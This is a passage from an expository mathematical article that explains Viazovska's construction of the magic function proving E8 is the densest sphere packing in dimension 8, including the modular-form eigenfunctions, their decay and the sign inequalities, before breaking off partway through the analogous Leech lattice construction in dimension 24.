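Cohn reports that no function of this kind yields the roots that a must have, and the table of Laplace transforms shows why. On the imaginary axis, F(it) = −t²φ(it). The q-expansion of a nonzero φ must contain a constant or a negative power of q, because an ordinary modular form of weight 0 is constant, and is therefore zero if it vanishes at infinity. So F(it) contains t² or t² times a growing exponential, and either one produces a pole. F(it) also lacks the constant multiple of t that would make a(0) nonzero.

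The rule for E2 under z → −1/z has an extra term in 1/z, which can supply what is missing. Suppose that

φ(−1/z) = φ(z) + u(z)/z + v(z)/z²,

where u and v also have period 1. Then

F(z) = z²φ(z) + z u(z) + v(z).

The second differences of z and 1 are both zero, so the new terms drop out and the second difference of F is still 2φ(z). On the imaginary axis, however, the new terms allow F to contain a multiple of t and an exponential without a power of t as a factor.

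A quasimodular form of weight 0 and depth 2 obeys this kind of rule. Greater depth would not work, because F would then include a multiple of 1/z, whose second difference is 2/(z(z² − 1)) instead of zero. The construction depends on the way quasimodular forms fail to be modular. Cohn told Quanta Magazine that he had always regarded them as "just a defective version of modular forms".

### Finding φ0

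The exponential e^(2πt) corresponds to q⁻¹, and no lower power of q may appear. We can therefore look for φ as a quasimodular form of weight 12 divided by Δ:

φ = (c₁E4³ + c₂E6² + c₃E2E4E6 + c₄E2²E4²)/Δ.

Slipper shows how the unwanted terms in the table determine the coefficients. Applying the rule for E2 gives

u = −(6i/π)(c₃E4E6 + 2c₄E2E4²)/Δ and v = −(36/π²)c₄E4²/Δ.

The requirements are then as follows:

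- To exclude t e^(2πt), the coefficient of q⁻¹ in u must vanish, so c₃ + 2c₄ = 0.
- To exclude t² e^(2πt), the coefficient of q⁻¹ in φ must vanish, so c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = 0.
- To exclude t², the constant term of φ must vanish, so 744c₁ − 984c₂ − 264c₃ + 456c₄ = 0.

Three equations in four unknowns leave only the overall scale free. Setting c₄ = 1 gives c₃ = −2, c₂ = 1 and c₁ = 0, and the numerator is a perfect square:

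φ0 = (E2E4 − E6)²/Δ = 518400q + 31104000q² + 870912000q³ + ….

Ramanujan's formula for the derivative of E4 gives E2E4 − E6 = 3q dE4/dq = 720(q + 18q² + 84q³ + …). Squaring this and dividing by Δ, which begins with q, gives φ0 = 518400q + …. Every coefficient of φ0 is positive because the derivative of E4 has positive coefficients and, by the product formula for Δ, so does 1/Δ.

The square also makes the transformation rule quick to derive. Replacing z by −1/z turns E2E4 − E6 into

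z⁶ (E2E4 − E6 − (6i/(πz))E4).

Squaring this and dividing by z¹²Δ gives

φ0(−1/z) = φ0(z) − (12i/π) φ₋₂(z)/z − (36/π²) φ₋₄(z)/z²,

where

φ₋₂ = E4(E2E4 − E6)/Δ = 720 + 203040q + …,

φ₋₄ = E4²/Δ = q⁻¹ + 504 + 73764q + ….

The subscripts give the weights. Setting z = it and multiplying by t² gives the weight function on the imaginary axis,

t²φ0(i/t) = t²φ0(it) − (12/π) t φ₋₂(it) + (36/π²) φ₋₄(it).

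The leading coefficients of the three expansions now determine its growth. As t tends to infinity,

t²φ0(i/t) = (36/π²)e^(2πt) − (8640/π)t + 18144/π² + a remainder of order t²e^(−2πt),

where 8640 = 12 × 720 and 18144 = 36 × 504. These are exactly the three kinds of term that the table permits.

### A definition that works for every r

With F(z) = φ0(−1/z)z², the sine formula becomes

a(r) = 4i sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ t²φ0(i/t) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

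The integral converges near t = 0, where φ0(i/t) is about 518400e^(−2π/t). For large t, the integrand behaves like e^(2πt) × e^(−πr²t), so the integral converges only when r² > 2. This range contains most of the required roots of a, but the formula does not directly give the values at 0 and √2. Taking the Fourier transform of a also requires its values on the whole space.

Viazovska therefore takes the four bent paths as the definition of a:

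| Path | Weight on the Gaussian e^(πir²z) |
|---|---|
| −1 to i | φ0(−1/(z + 1)) (z + 1)² |
| 1 to i | φ0(−1/(z − 1)) (z − 1)² |
| 0 to i | −2φ0(−1/z) z² |
| i to i∞ | 2φ0(z) |

On the last path, the second difference of F is 2φ0(z), which decays like e^(−2πt). The exponential growth that restricted the sine formula has cancelled, so the integral converges even at r = 0. On the other three paths z stays bounded, and the integrals could diverge only at the endpoints −1, 1 and 0. As z approaches these points, the argument of φ0 tends to i∞, so φ0 tends to zero extremely fast.

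For r > √2, this definition agrees with the sine formula, because bending the paths does not change the integral. The vertical line above −1 and its bent replacement differ only by a horizontal segment at height y. On that segment the weight is at most a constant times e^(2πy) and the Gaussian has size e^(−πr²y), so the segment's contribution tends to zero as y grows. The integrand has no poles between the two paths, since Δ has no zeros in the upper half-plane. The same argument applies to the line above 1.

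### Why a equals its own Fourier transform

To compute â, we exchange the order of integration and take the Fourier transform of the Gaussian inside each integral. The exchange needs justification near −1, 1 and 0, where the imaginary part y of z tends to zero and the Gaussian becomes very wide. The integral of the Gaussian's absolute value over eight-dimensional space is y⁻⁴, but the factor φ0 tends to zero faster than any power of y. The double integral therefore converges absolutely, so the exchange is valid.

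Inside each integral, the Gaussian becomes z⁻⁴e^(πir²(−1/z)). Now substitute w = −1/z, so that z⁻⁴ = w⁴ and dz = w⁻²dw.

On the path from −1 to i, the new variable w runs from 1 to i. Since z + 1 = (w − 1)/w, the powers of z and w combine to (w − 1)², and the argument of φ0 becomes

−1/(z + 1) = −w/(w − 1) = −1 − 1/(w − 1).

Since φ0 has period 1, we can drop the leading −1 from its argument. This leaves φ0(−1/(w − 1))(w − 1)² integrated from 1 to i, which is the term a already has on that path.

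On the path from 1 to i, w runs from −1 to i. Here z − 1 = −(w + 1)/w, so the argument of φ0 becomes 1 − 1/(w + 1). Because φ0 has period 1, we can drop the 1. The integral then becomes the original piece from −1 to i, so the transform exchanges the two arcs.

On the path from 0 to i, the powers of w cancel completely:

w⁻² × w⁴ × w⁻² = 1.

The weight becomes −2φ0(w) on a path from i∞ down to i. Reversing the path changes the sign and gives 2φ0(w) from i to i∞, which is the original upper piece.

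The path from i to i∞ becomes a path from i to 0 in w, with the factor 2φ0(−1/w)w² in the integrand. Reversing the direction changes the factor to −2φ0(−1/w)w², which gives the original piece from 0 to i. The four transformed pieces therefore add up to a, so â = a.

This calculation used only the period of φ0. The second-difference rule was needed earlier to show that the four integrals agree with the sine formula and therefore have the right roots. A function with period 1 that decays like φ0 but lacks the second-difference rule would still give an eigenfunction, but that eigenfunction need not vanish at the lengths of E8.

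### Decay

The linear programming bound requires a function that decays quickly, and the function a is Schwartz. The proof starts by bounding φ0, which is q times a power series that converges whenever |q| < 1. When the imaginary part y of z is at least ½, |φ0(z)| is therefore at most a constant times e^(−2πy).

For the piece from −1 to i, substitute w = −1/(z + 1). As z moves along the unit circle, w comes down a vertical line with real part −½, from i∞ to (−1 + i)/2. Its imaginary part t is never below ½, so the estimate applies. The Gaussian has size e^(−πr²t/(t² + ¼)), which is at most e^(−πr²/(2t)) for these values of t. Up to a constant, the piece is no larger than

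∫ e^(−2πt) e^(−πr²/(2t)) dt, with t from ½ to infinity.

Viazovska bounds an integral of this type with a Bessel function. Slipper uses a more elementary method, splitting the integral at t = r/2, where the two exponents are equal. The second factor is at most e^(−πr) when t is below r/2, and the first factor has the same bound when t is above r/2. The integral is therefore at most a constant times (1 + r)e^(−πr).

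The piece from 1 to i is a mirror image, and the piece from 0 to i leads to a similar integral. The remaining piece is smaller still, at most a constant times

∫ e^(−2πt) e^(−πr²t) dt = e^(−π(r²+2))/(π(r² + 2)), with t from 1 to infinity.

Differentiating a with respect to the coordinates of x multiplies the integrands by polynomials in z and those coordinates. These factors cannot overcome the exponential decay, so every derivative of a also decays faster than any inverse power of r.

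Viazovska herself estimates φ0 by bounding its coefficients, and she also needs this bound for the final inequalities. She shows that the coefficient of qⁿ is at most 2e^(4π√n), using the convergent series for the coefficients of weakly holomorphic forms. Slipper gets growth of the same order, up to a constant, using positivity instead. Since every term of φ0(it) is positive, the coefficient of qⁿ is at most e^(2πnt)φ0(it) for any t. Choosing t = 1/√n and applying the transformation rule gives the bound.

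### Extending the sine formula

The integral over four paths defines a everywhere, but the sine formula is much better for reading off roots and signs. To extend it below √2, we subtract the three growing terms from the weight function and integrate them separately. For r > √2 their integrals are the ones in the table, and the result is

a(r) = 4i sin²(πr²/2) × [ 36/(π³(r² − 2)) − 8640/(π³r⁴) + 18144/(π³r²) + I(r) ],

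where

I(r) = ∫ ( t²φ0(i/t) − (36/π²)e^(2πt) + (8640/π)t − 18144/π² ) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

After the subtraction, the integrand is of order t²e^(−2πt) for large t, so I(r) converges for every real r and for complex r close to the real line.

The rearranged formula has so far been shown only for r > √2, but both sides are analytic functions of r in a neighbourhood of the real line. The four integrals that define a on the left converge there, and the zeros of the sine factor on the right cancel the poles of the fractions at 0 and ±√2. By analytic continuation, the two sides agree for all r ≥ 0, which gives the values of a for 0 ≤ r ≤ √2, where the original sine formula does not apply.

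### The values at 0 and √2

Near r = 0 the sine factor is approximately π²r⁴/4. Of the terms in the square brackets, only the one with r⁴ in its denominator affects the value at 0 itself:

a(0) = 4i × (π²/4) × (−8640/π³) = −8640i/π.

Near √2 we can write r² = 2 + ε. The sine factor is then about π²ε²/4, while the largest term in the brackets is 36/(π³ε). Their product is proportional to ε, so a(√2) = 0. More precisely, a is about 36iε/π there, and since ε is approximately 2√2(r − √2), the slope is

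a′(√2) = 72√2 i/π.

The root at √2 is simple, as planned. At 2, √6, √8 and so on, the expression in brackets has no poles, so the double roots of the sine factor remain.

Poisson summation gives an independent check on the values of a(0) and a′(√2). Differentiating the identity for a stretched copy of a, as in the calculation of the slopes of the magic functions, gives 480√2 a′(√2) = −8a(0), because a is its own Fourier transform. With those values, both sides equal 69120i/π.

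The expansion near 0 also explains one of the unexplained fractions that Cohn and Miller had found. The term in 1/r² contributes 18144ir²/π, so

a(r)/a(0) = 1 − (18144/8640)r² + … = 1 − (21/10)r² + ….

The part of g with eigenvalue +1 is the average of g and ĝ, so its coefficient should be −21/10, the average of the conjectured −27/10 for g and −3/2 for ĝ. Slipper takes the agreement with this value as a sure sign that the method is on the right track, because the earlier conditions had already fixed φ0 up to scale and left nothing else to adjust. The fraction comes from 504 and 720 in the expansions of φ₋₄ and φ₋₂, and the powers of π cancel.

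Viazovska chose a to have purely imaginary values, which simplifies some of her calculations. Multiplying by πi/8640 makes the function real and its value at the origin 1. Since φ0(i/t) is positive for every t > 0, the integral in the sine formula is positive for r > √2. The rescaled function is therefore negative beyond √2 except at its double roots. This meets the sign condition on g, but the function is its own Fourier transform, so it cannot be g, because ĝ must never be negative. In ĝ, the function b has to cancel the slope of a at √2 and turn the simple root there into a double one.

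## The function with eigenvalue −1 and the finished proof in dimension 8

The second eigenfunction, b, is easier to build than a. The magic function g is a combination αa + βb, and its transform ĝ is αa − βb, so g(0) = ĝ(0) requires b(0) = 0. The weight function for b therefore doesn't need the term in t that required E2 for a, so ordinary modular forms are enough.

### Three forms of weight −2

We start from the same kind of sine formula as for a,

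b(r) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ ψI(z) e^(πir²z) dz, with z from 0 to i∞,

where ψI is still to be found. Suppose that it is a weakly holomorphic form of weight −2 for Γ(2), and define two more functions by applying the maps T and S:

ψT(z) = ψI(z + 1) and ψS(z) = z² ψI(−1/z).

Since ψI has period 2, ψI(z − 1) is also ψT(z). Bending the contours as before puts the weight ψT on both arcs, −2ψI on the path from 0 to i, and the second difference 2ψT − 2ψI on the path from i to i∞. The Fourier transform exchanges the last two paths, and b̂ = −b if the second difference equals −2ψS. This gives the condition

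ψT + ψS = ψI,

which does for b what the second-difference rule did for a. It also makes the two arcs match. Applying S to both sides turns ψI into ψS and ψS into ψI, so it turns ψT into ψS − ψI = −ψT, as b̂ = −b requires.

A nonzero form for the full modular group cannot satisfy this condition, because ψT and ψS would both equal ψI. Viazovska instead starts from

h = 128 (θ00⁴ + θ01⁴)/θ10⁸ = q⁻¹ + 16 − 132q + 640q² − ….

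Up to sign, applying S and T to h produces only two other functions,

h₁ = 128 (θ00⁴ + θ10⁴)/θ01⁸ and h₂ = 128 (θ01⁴ − θ10⁴)/θ00⁸.

The rules for the fourth powers of the theta functions give:

| F(z) | F(z + 1) | z² F(−1/z) |
|---|---|---|
| h | h | −h₁ |
| h₁ | h₂ | −h |
| h₂ | h₁ | h₂ |

Viazovska's choice is ψI = h + h₂. The table then gives ψT = h + h₁ and ψS = h₂ − h₁, and adding these two gives ψI. None of the functions has a pole in the upper half-plane, because the theta functions have no zeros there. Their expansions are

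ψI = q⁻¹ + 144 − 5120q^(1/2) + 70524q − 626688q^(3/2) + …,

ψT = q⁻¹ + 144 + 5120q^(1/2) + 70524q + 626688q^(3/2) + …,

ψS = −10240q^(1/2) − 1253376q^(3/2) − 48328704q^(5/2) − ….

### Why no other choice works

The growth conditions determine ψI up to scale, just as they determined φ0. Suppose that neither ψI nor any function obtained from it by S and T contains a power of q below q⁻¹. Then ΔψI is an ordinary modular form of weight 10 for Γ(2), and these forms make up a six-dimensional space. The condition ψT + ψS = ψI leaves only two dimensions, spanned after division by Δ by

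E4²θ01⁴/Δ = q⁻¹ − 8q^(−1/2) + … and E6θ01⁴(θ00⁴ + θ10⁴)/Δ = q⁻¹ + 16q^(−1/2) + ….

For the first of these, the condition is just the Jacobi identity, θ01⁴ = θ00⁴ − θ10⁴, multiplied by E4²/Δ.

The power q^(−1/2) did not arise for a, where only whole powers of q occur. On the imaginary axis it is e^(πt), whose Laplace transform is 1/(π(r² − 1)). This has a pole at r = 1, where sin²(πr²/2) equals 1 and cannot cancel it. We therefore have to take twice the first function plus the second, and dividing by 3 makes the coefficient of q⁻¹ equal to 1:

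ψI = θ01⁴ (2E4² + E6(θ00⁴ + θ10⁴))/(3Δ).

The constant term of this expression is 144, as in the expansion above. The same combination removes the q^(−1/2) term from ψS, so ψS decays as the imaginary part of its argument tends to infinity.

### The same four paths with one sign changed

Since ψI(z) = z²ψS(−1/z), we can write all the weights in terms of ψS. Hariharan points out how closely the result resembles the definition of a, with ψS in the place of φ0:

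| Path | Weight in a | Weight in b |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to i | φ0(−1/(z + 1)) (z + 1)² | ψS(−1/(z + 1)) (z + 1)² |
| 1 to i | φ0(−1/(z − 1)) (z − 1)² | ψS(−1/(z − 1)) (z − 1)² |
| 0 to i | −2φ0(−1/z) z² | −2ψS(−1/z) z² |
| i to i∞ | 2φ0(z) | −2ψS(z) |

With two changes, the proof that â = a also proves that b̂ = −b. On the arcs, the earlier proof used φ0(z + 1) = φ0(z) to drop a 1 from the argument of φ0. Since ψS contains only odd powers of q^(1/2), ψS(z + 1) = −ψS(z), and the same step now introduces a factor of −1. On the imaginary axis, the factor of −1 comes from the reversed sign in the last row of the table.

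As before, the integrals converge because the integrand decays exponentially. When the imaginary part y is large, ψS is of order e^(−πy). It decays more slowly than φ0, which is of order e^(−2πy), but still fast enough to make b a Schwartz function.

### The values of b near 0 and √2

On the imaginary axis z = it and dz = i dt, so for r > √2

b(r) = −4i sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ ψI(it) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

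The corresponding formula for a begins with +4i, because its integrand contains z² = −t². For large t, ψI(it) is e^(2πt) + 144 plus a remainder of order e^(−πt). Integrating the first two terms separately extends the formula to all r ≥ 0:

b(r) = −4i sin²(πr²/2) × [ 1/(π(r² − 2)) + 144/(πr²) + J(r) ],

J(r) = ∫ (ψI(it) − e^(2πt) − 144) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

Near r = 0 the sine factor is about π²r⁴/4, so b(r) is about −144πi r², and b(0) = 0 as planned. Poisson summation over E8 also gives b(0) = 0, since b̂ = −b and b vanishes at every other lattice vector. Near r = √2, with r² = 2 + ε, b(r) is about −πiε, so b has a simple root at √2 with slope b′(√2) = −2√2πi.

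### The formula for g

Two conditions determine α and β. Since a(0) = −8640i/π and b(0) = 0, the condition g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1 gives α = πi/8640.

The other condition is that ĝ = αa − βb must have a double root at √2. With r² = 2 + ε, a is about 36iε/π and b is about −πiε, so the terms in ε cancel when

36iα/π + πiβ = 0, or β = −36α/π² = −i/(240π).

The magic function in dimension 8 is therefore

g = (πi/8640) a − (i/(240π)) b.

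In g, the two slopes at √2 add instead of cancelling, so g′(√2) = 2αa′(√2) = −1/(30√2). This agrees with the value that Poisson summation gave before anyone had a formula for g.

The expansion at the origin provides a further check. We already have αa = 1 − (21/10)r² + …, and the contribution of βb is

(−i/(240π)) × (−144πi r²) = −(144/240)r² = −(3/5)r².

Adding and subtracting these gives

g = 1 − (27/10)r² + … and ĝ = 1 − (3/2)r² + …,

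the two fractions that Cohn and Miller had conjectured from their numerical work. They come from the constant terms 504, 720 and 144 in the expansions of φ₋₄, φ₋₂ and ψI. The coefficients of r⁴ also depend on integrals over all t, so there is no similar reason to expect them to be rational.

The formula in Viazovska's paper mistakenly has a plus sign in front of the term in b. When she substitutes z = it into the sine formula for b, she writes 4i instead of −4i, which reverses the sign of b′(√2) and therefore of β. If we define b by its contour integrals, as she does, the printed combination is ĝ, which is never negative, instead of g, which must be negative just beyond √2. The proof is still valid because she derives the inequalities from later integral formulas for g and ĝ, which have the correct signs.

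Viazovska's published version in the *Annals of Mathematics* has the same sign error. *Sphere Packing in Lean* (Birkbeck, Hariharan and colleagues, 2025) repeats it in its blueprint, a detailed written proof meant as the plan for a computer-checked one. The later web version still has the plus sign. *Typo in Blueprint* (Appenzeller, 2025) reported a different missing minus sign, in the blueprint's explicit formula for ψS.

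### Two inequalities

Substituting the sine formulas for a and b into g gives, for r > √2,

g(r) = (π/2160) sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt,

A(t) = −t²φ0(i/t) − (36/π²) ψI(it),

with t from 0 to infinity. For ĝ, the sign of the ψI term changes:

ĝ(r) = (π/2160) sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ B(t) e^(−πr²t) dt,

B(t) = −t²φ0(i/t) + (36/π²) ψI(it).

It is now enough to prove that A(t) < 0 and B(t) > 0 for every t > 0. The integrals then have the same signs as A and B, respectively, and the squared sine is never negative, so g and ĝ have the signs that the linear programming bound requires.

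The formula for g is valid only beyond √2, which is where g must not be positive. But ĝ must be nonnegative everywhere, so its formula has to hold at smaller distances too. It does, because the choice of β that gives ĝ a double root at √2 also removes the exponential growth from B. For large t,

A(t) ≈ −(72/π²)e^(2πt) + (8640/π)t − 23328/π²,

B(t) ≈ (8640/π)t − 12960/π²,

with remainders that tend to zero. The integral for ĝ therefore converges for every r > 0.

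The inequality for A is the easier one, as *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings* points out, because φ0(it) and −ψS(it) are both positive. We already know that φ0(it) is positive from its q-expansion. For ψS, Birkbeck and colleagues derive the formula

ψS = −θ10¹² (2θ10⁸ + 5θ10⁴θ01⁴ + 5θ01⁸)/(2Δ).

On the imaginary axis, θ10, θ01 and Δ are all positive, so ψS is negative. Since ψI(it) = −t²ψS(i/t), both terms of A are negative.

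In B, the two terms have opposite signs. Replacing t by 1/t turns the condition B(t) > 0 into

φ0(it) < −(36/π²) ψS(it) for every t > 0.

When t is large, this is clear from the first terms of the expansions, because the left side is about 518400e^(−2πt) and the right side is about (368640/π²)e^(−πt). As t tends to 0, however, the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 because their fastest-growing terms are equal, so comparing leading terms is no longer enough.

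### The computer check of 2016

Viazovska proved both inequalities by the same method, using a computer. She splits the range at t = 1 and writes A and B differently on each side. For t ≤ 1, she replaces ψI(it) by −t²ψS(i/t), so that every term contains a power of e^(−π/t). For t ≥ 1, the transformation rule for φ0 gives

B(t) = −t²φ0(it) + (12/π) t φ₋₂(it) − (36/π²) φ₋₄(it) + (36/π²) ψI(it),

and the expansions are in powers of e^(−πt). The corresponding formula for A has a minus sign before the last term. Small powers make a series converge quickly, and at t = 1, the worst point for both expansions, e^(−π) is still only about 0.043.

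She then keeps all the terms before the sixth power of e^(−π/t) or e^(−πt). For B with t ≤ 1, this leaves

t² × [ (368640/π²)e^(−π/t) − 518400e^(−2π/t) + (45121536/π²)e^(−3π/t) − 31104000e^(−4π/t) + (1739833344/π²)e^(−5π/t) ].

To bound the terms she has dropped, she uses the fact that the coefficient of qⁿ in each of φ0, φ₋₂, φ₋₄, ψI and ψS is at most 2e^(4π√n) in absolute value for n > 0. For t ≥ 1, the dropped terms therefore add up to at most

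(t² + 12t/π + 36/π²) × Σ 2e^(2√2π√m) e^(−πmt), over m = 6, 7, 8, ….

A similar bound holds for t ≤ 1. The sum converges because πmt eventually grows much faster than √m.

At t = 1, for example, the truncated expansion of B for large t gives about 927, and the bound on the dropped terms is about 411, so B(1) is positive. The bound is crude, since the actual error there is only about 1.

A calculation like this covers only one value of t and is subject to rounding errors, so Viazovska used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by an interval certain to contain it and rounds the endpoints outwards at every step. If the interval computed for a whole range of t lies above zero, the function is positive throughout that range. She used this method to verify that the shortened expansions of A are negative and those of B are positive, and that each is at least as large in absolute value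 as the bound on its error.

Opinions differ on how much the proof relied on computers. De Laat and Vallentin remark in their interview that the proofs in dimensions 8 and 24 need almost no computer assistance. Romik (2023), in *On Viazovska's modular form inequalities*, describes the original proof of the inequalities as relying heavily on computer calculations. Both descriptions are reasonable, because constructing g and establishing its roots and transform require no computer, but the 2016 proof that B is positive did. Cohn wrote that year that no simple proof of the inequalities was known. Proofs that do not need a computer came later.

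### The theorem

The function g is a radial Schwartz function with real values. It satisfies g(0) = ĝ(0) = 1, it is never positive from √2 onwards, and ĝ is never negative. These are the conditions of the linear programming bound with r = √2, so no packing of equal balls in dimension 8 has density greater than vol B(√2/2) = π⁴/384. The E8 lattice has exactly this density, and therefore

Δ₈ = π⁴/384 ≈ 0.25367.

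The inequalities also show that E8 is the only densest periodic packing, up to scaling and rigid motions. Since A(t) is strictly negative, the integral for g is never zero when r > √2, so g can vanish there only where the sine factor does, at 2, √6, √8 and so on. Cohn and Elkies needed this property for their 2003 uniqueness argument.

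## The proof for the Leech lattice in dimension 24

On 21 March 2016, one week after Viazovska's paper appeared, she, Henry Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Stephen Miller and Danylo Radchenko posted a proof that no packing of equal balls in 24 dimensions is denser than the Leech lattice. Their magic function g24 again combines two Fourier eigenfunctions, each a squared sine times a Laplace transform. Slipper finds almost no new ideas in the argument, but the modular forms are more complicated, and checking the signs takes more work because the Leech lattice has no vectors of length √2.

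### The week of 14 March

Each of the five worked from a different place, and they communicated by phone, email and Skype. Cohn had already written papers with both Miller and Kumar, and Radchenko had worked with Viazovska. Miller described the week to de Laat and Vallentin. On Tuesday morning, the day after Viazovska posted her proof, the group began to connect her formulas with the numerical patterns that Cohn and Miller had found. By Wednesday they had rewritten her forms as quotients and could see what the q-expansions had to look like in dimension 24. On Thursday they had the right space of modular forms and a program to search it. They found the eigenfunction with eigenvalue +1 that night and the one with eigenvalue −1 on Friday morning. Graphs suggested that the signs were right, but the group had not yet proved this rigorously.

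The search was quick because Cohn and Miller had already guessed exact fractions for several properties of g24. Each guess gave a linear equation for the coefficients of the modular forms, so the group could solve for them exactly. In the finished paper, Cohn and colleagues point out that they could have done without the guesses, because the modular forms are determined up to scale by their growth.

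### The rule for the weights

The dimension d affects the construction through the Fourier transform of a complex Gaussian, which has the factor (i/z)^(d/2) in front. When d is a multiple of 4, this factor equals (−1)^(d/4) z^(−d/2). If a Gaussian has weight H(z) along some path, taking the transform and substituting −1/z for z produces the weight

(−1)^(d/4) H(−1/z) z^(d/2 − 2)

on the new path. The power of z is 2 in dimension 8 and 10 in dimension 24.

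For the eigenfunction built from a quasimodular form φ, the weight function is F(z) = φ(−1/z) z^(d/2 − 2), and its second difference has to equal 2φ(z). As in dimension 8, this works if F(z) = z²φ(z) + zu(z) + v(z), where φ, u and v have period 1. Dividing by the power of z gives

φ(−1/z) = z^(4 − d/2) (φ(z) + u(z)/z + v(z)/z²),

so φ has weight 4 − d/2 and depth 2. For the other eigenfunction, ψS(z) = z^(d/2 − 2) ψI(−1/z) must again be a form for Γ(2) of the same weight as ψI, and that weight is 2 − d/2.

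Cohn and Gonçalves (2017), in *An optimal uncertainty principle in twelve dimensions via modular forms*, state this rule for every d divisible by 4. The sign (−1)^(d/4) determines which eigenvalue each construction produces:

| Dimension | Quasimodular form | Form for Γ(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | weight 0, eigenvalue +1 | weight −2, eigenvalue −1 |
| 12 | weight −2, eigenvalue −1 | weight −4, eigenvalue +1 |
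| 24 | weight −8, eigenvalue +1 | weight −10, eigenvalue −1 |

In dimension 12 the eigenvalues are swapped. Cohn and Gonçalves used the form of weight −4 to build a function that equals its own Fourier transform, vanishes at the origin and is nonnegative at distances of √2 or more from the origin. They proved that no nonzero function with these properties can have its last sign change at a distance less than √2.

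These weights are also necessary. In *Eigenfunctions of the Fourier Transform with specified zeros*, Feigenbaum, Grabner and Hardin (2019) proved that, under suitable growth conditions, a squared sine times a Laplace transform is an eigenfunction only if its weight function comes from forms of this kind. They found that the second construction also allows one other term, a form for the full modular group multiplied by the logarithm of θ10⁴/θ00⁴. This term cannot be used in dimension 24. A nonzero form of weight −10 for the full group must contain q⁻² or a lower power, because otherwise multiplying it by Δ would give a nonzero modular form of weight 2, and none exists. On the imaginary axis the logarithm grows like −πt, so the product would contain t e^(4πt) or something larger, and g24 would lack the required root at 2.

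### Why Δ² replaces Δ

As in dimension 8, growing terms in the weight function must cancel the surplus roots of the squared sine. The magic function g24 needs a simple root at 2 and the value 1 at the origin, but at √2 it need not vanish at all. The weight function on the imaginary axis may therefore contain the following growing terms:

| Term | Effect after multiplying by sin²(πr²/2) |
|---|---|
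| e^(4πt) | simple root at 2 |
| t e^(2πt) | nonzero value at √2 |
| e^(2πt) | simple root at √2 |
| t | nonzero value at 0 |
| 1 | double root at 0 |

The terms t²e^(2πt) and t² would create poles, and e^(6πt) would leave only a simple root at √6, where g24 needs a double one.

The term e^(4πt) corresponds to q⁻². Since 1/Δ begins with q⁻¹, dividing a modular form by Δ cannot produce q⁻², but dividing by Δ² can. Each factor of Δ has weight 12, so the numerators must have weight −8 + 24 = 16 for φ and −10 + 24 = 14 for ψI.

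Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the same connection between growth and roots more generally. For the eigenfunctions they build from quasimodular forms, the exponential growth of the weight function determines the last simple root, at r² = 2⌊(d + 4)/16⌋ + 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This gives r² = 2 in dimension 8 and r² = 4 in dimension 24, the squared lengths of the shortest vectors in E8 and the Leech lattice. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) notes that their general construction recovers the known functions in dimensions 8, 12 and 24.

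### Finding φ

Quasimodular forms of weight 16 and depth at most 2 make up a five-dimensional space, so we can write

φ = (c₁E4⁴ + c₂E6²E4 + c₃E6E4²E2 + c₄E4³E2² + c₅E6²E2²)/Δ².

The transformation rule for E2 gives

z⁸ φ(−1/z) = φ(z) + φ₁(z)/z + φ₂(z)/z²,

where

φ₁ = −(6i/π)(c₃E6E4² + 2E2(c₄E4³ + c₅E6²))/Δ²,

φ₂ = −(36/π²)(c₄E4³ + c₅E6²)/Δ².

On the imaginary axis the weight function is

t¹⁰φ(i/t) = t²φ(it) − itφ₁(it) − φ₂(it).

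To keep out t e^(4πt), the coefficient of q⁻² in φ₁ must be zero. To keep out every growing term with the factor t², and t² itself, φ must have no terms in q⁻², q⁻¹ or q⁰. Expanding the Eisenstein series turns these requirements into four equations:

- c₃ + 2c₄ + 2c₅ = 0,
- c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ = 0,
- 20c₁ − 16c₂ − c₃ + 14c₄ − 22c₅ = 0,
- 410c₁ − 22c₂ − 227c₃ + 168c₄ + 312c₅ = 0.

The first three give c₁ = c₅ and c₂ = c₄, and the last then becomes 49c₁ + 25c₂ = 0. Only the overall scale remains free. With c₁ = 25,

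φ = (25E4⁴ − 49E6²E4 + 48E6E4²E2 − 49E4³E2² + 25E6²E2²)/Δ²

= −3657830400q − 314573414400q² − 13716864000000q³ − ….

The other two functions begin

φ₁ = (i/π)(725760q⁻¹ + 113218560 + …),

φ₂ = (1/π²)(864q⁻² + 2218752q⁻¹ + 223140096 + …).

The eigenfunction with eigenvalue +1, which we can call a24, is

a24(r) = 4i sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ t¹⁰φ(i/t) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity,

for r > 2. Bending the contours as in dimension 8 extends it to all r and shows that it equals its own transform. Subtracting the growing terms and integrating them separately, again as in dimension 8, gives its values at the exceptional points:

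- a24(0) = 113218560i/π,
- a24(√2) = 725760i/π,
- a24(2) = 0, with slope −3456i/π.

### Finding ψI

Let X = θ01⁴ and Y = θ10⁴. The modular forms of weight 14 for Γ(2) are the linear combinations of X⁷, X⁶Y, …, Y⁷, which form an eight-dimensional space. Cohn and colleagues found that the condition ψS + ψT = ψI reduces this space to three dimensions, and that the growth conditions then leave a single form up to scale.

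Taking the conditions in the opposite order makes the calculation short enough to do by hand. Write ψI = P(X, Y)/Δ². The rules for the theta functions give

ψS = −P(Y, X)/Δ² and ψT = P(X + Y, −Y)/Δ².

For the transform of the eigenfunction to exist, ψS must decay as t grows. Since Y begins with 16q^(1/2), a term YᵏX^(7−k)/Δ² begins with a multiple of q^(k/2 − 2), which decays only for k ≥ 5. So P has just three terms,

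P = c₀X⁷ + c₁X⁶Y + c₂X⁵Y².

In the equation ψS + ψT = ψI, the coefficients of X⁶Y give 7c₀ − c₁ = c₁, and those of X⁴Y³ give 35c₀ − 15c₁ + 5c₂ = 0. Therefore c₁ = c₂ = 7c₀/2, and the remaining coefficients agree as well. Taking c₀ = 2 gives

ψI = (2θ01²⁸ + 7θ01²⁴θ10⁴ + 7θ01²⁰θ10⁸)/Δ²

= 2q⁻² − 464q⁻¹ + 172128 − 3670016q^(1/2) + 47238464q − …,

ψS = −(2θ10²⁸ + 7θ10²⁴θ01⁴ + 7θ10²⁰θ01⁸)/Δ²

= −7340032q^(1/2) − 918552576q^(3/2) − ….

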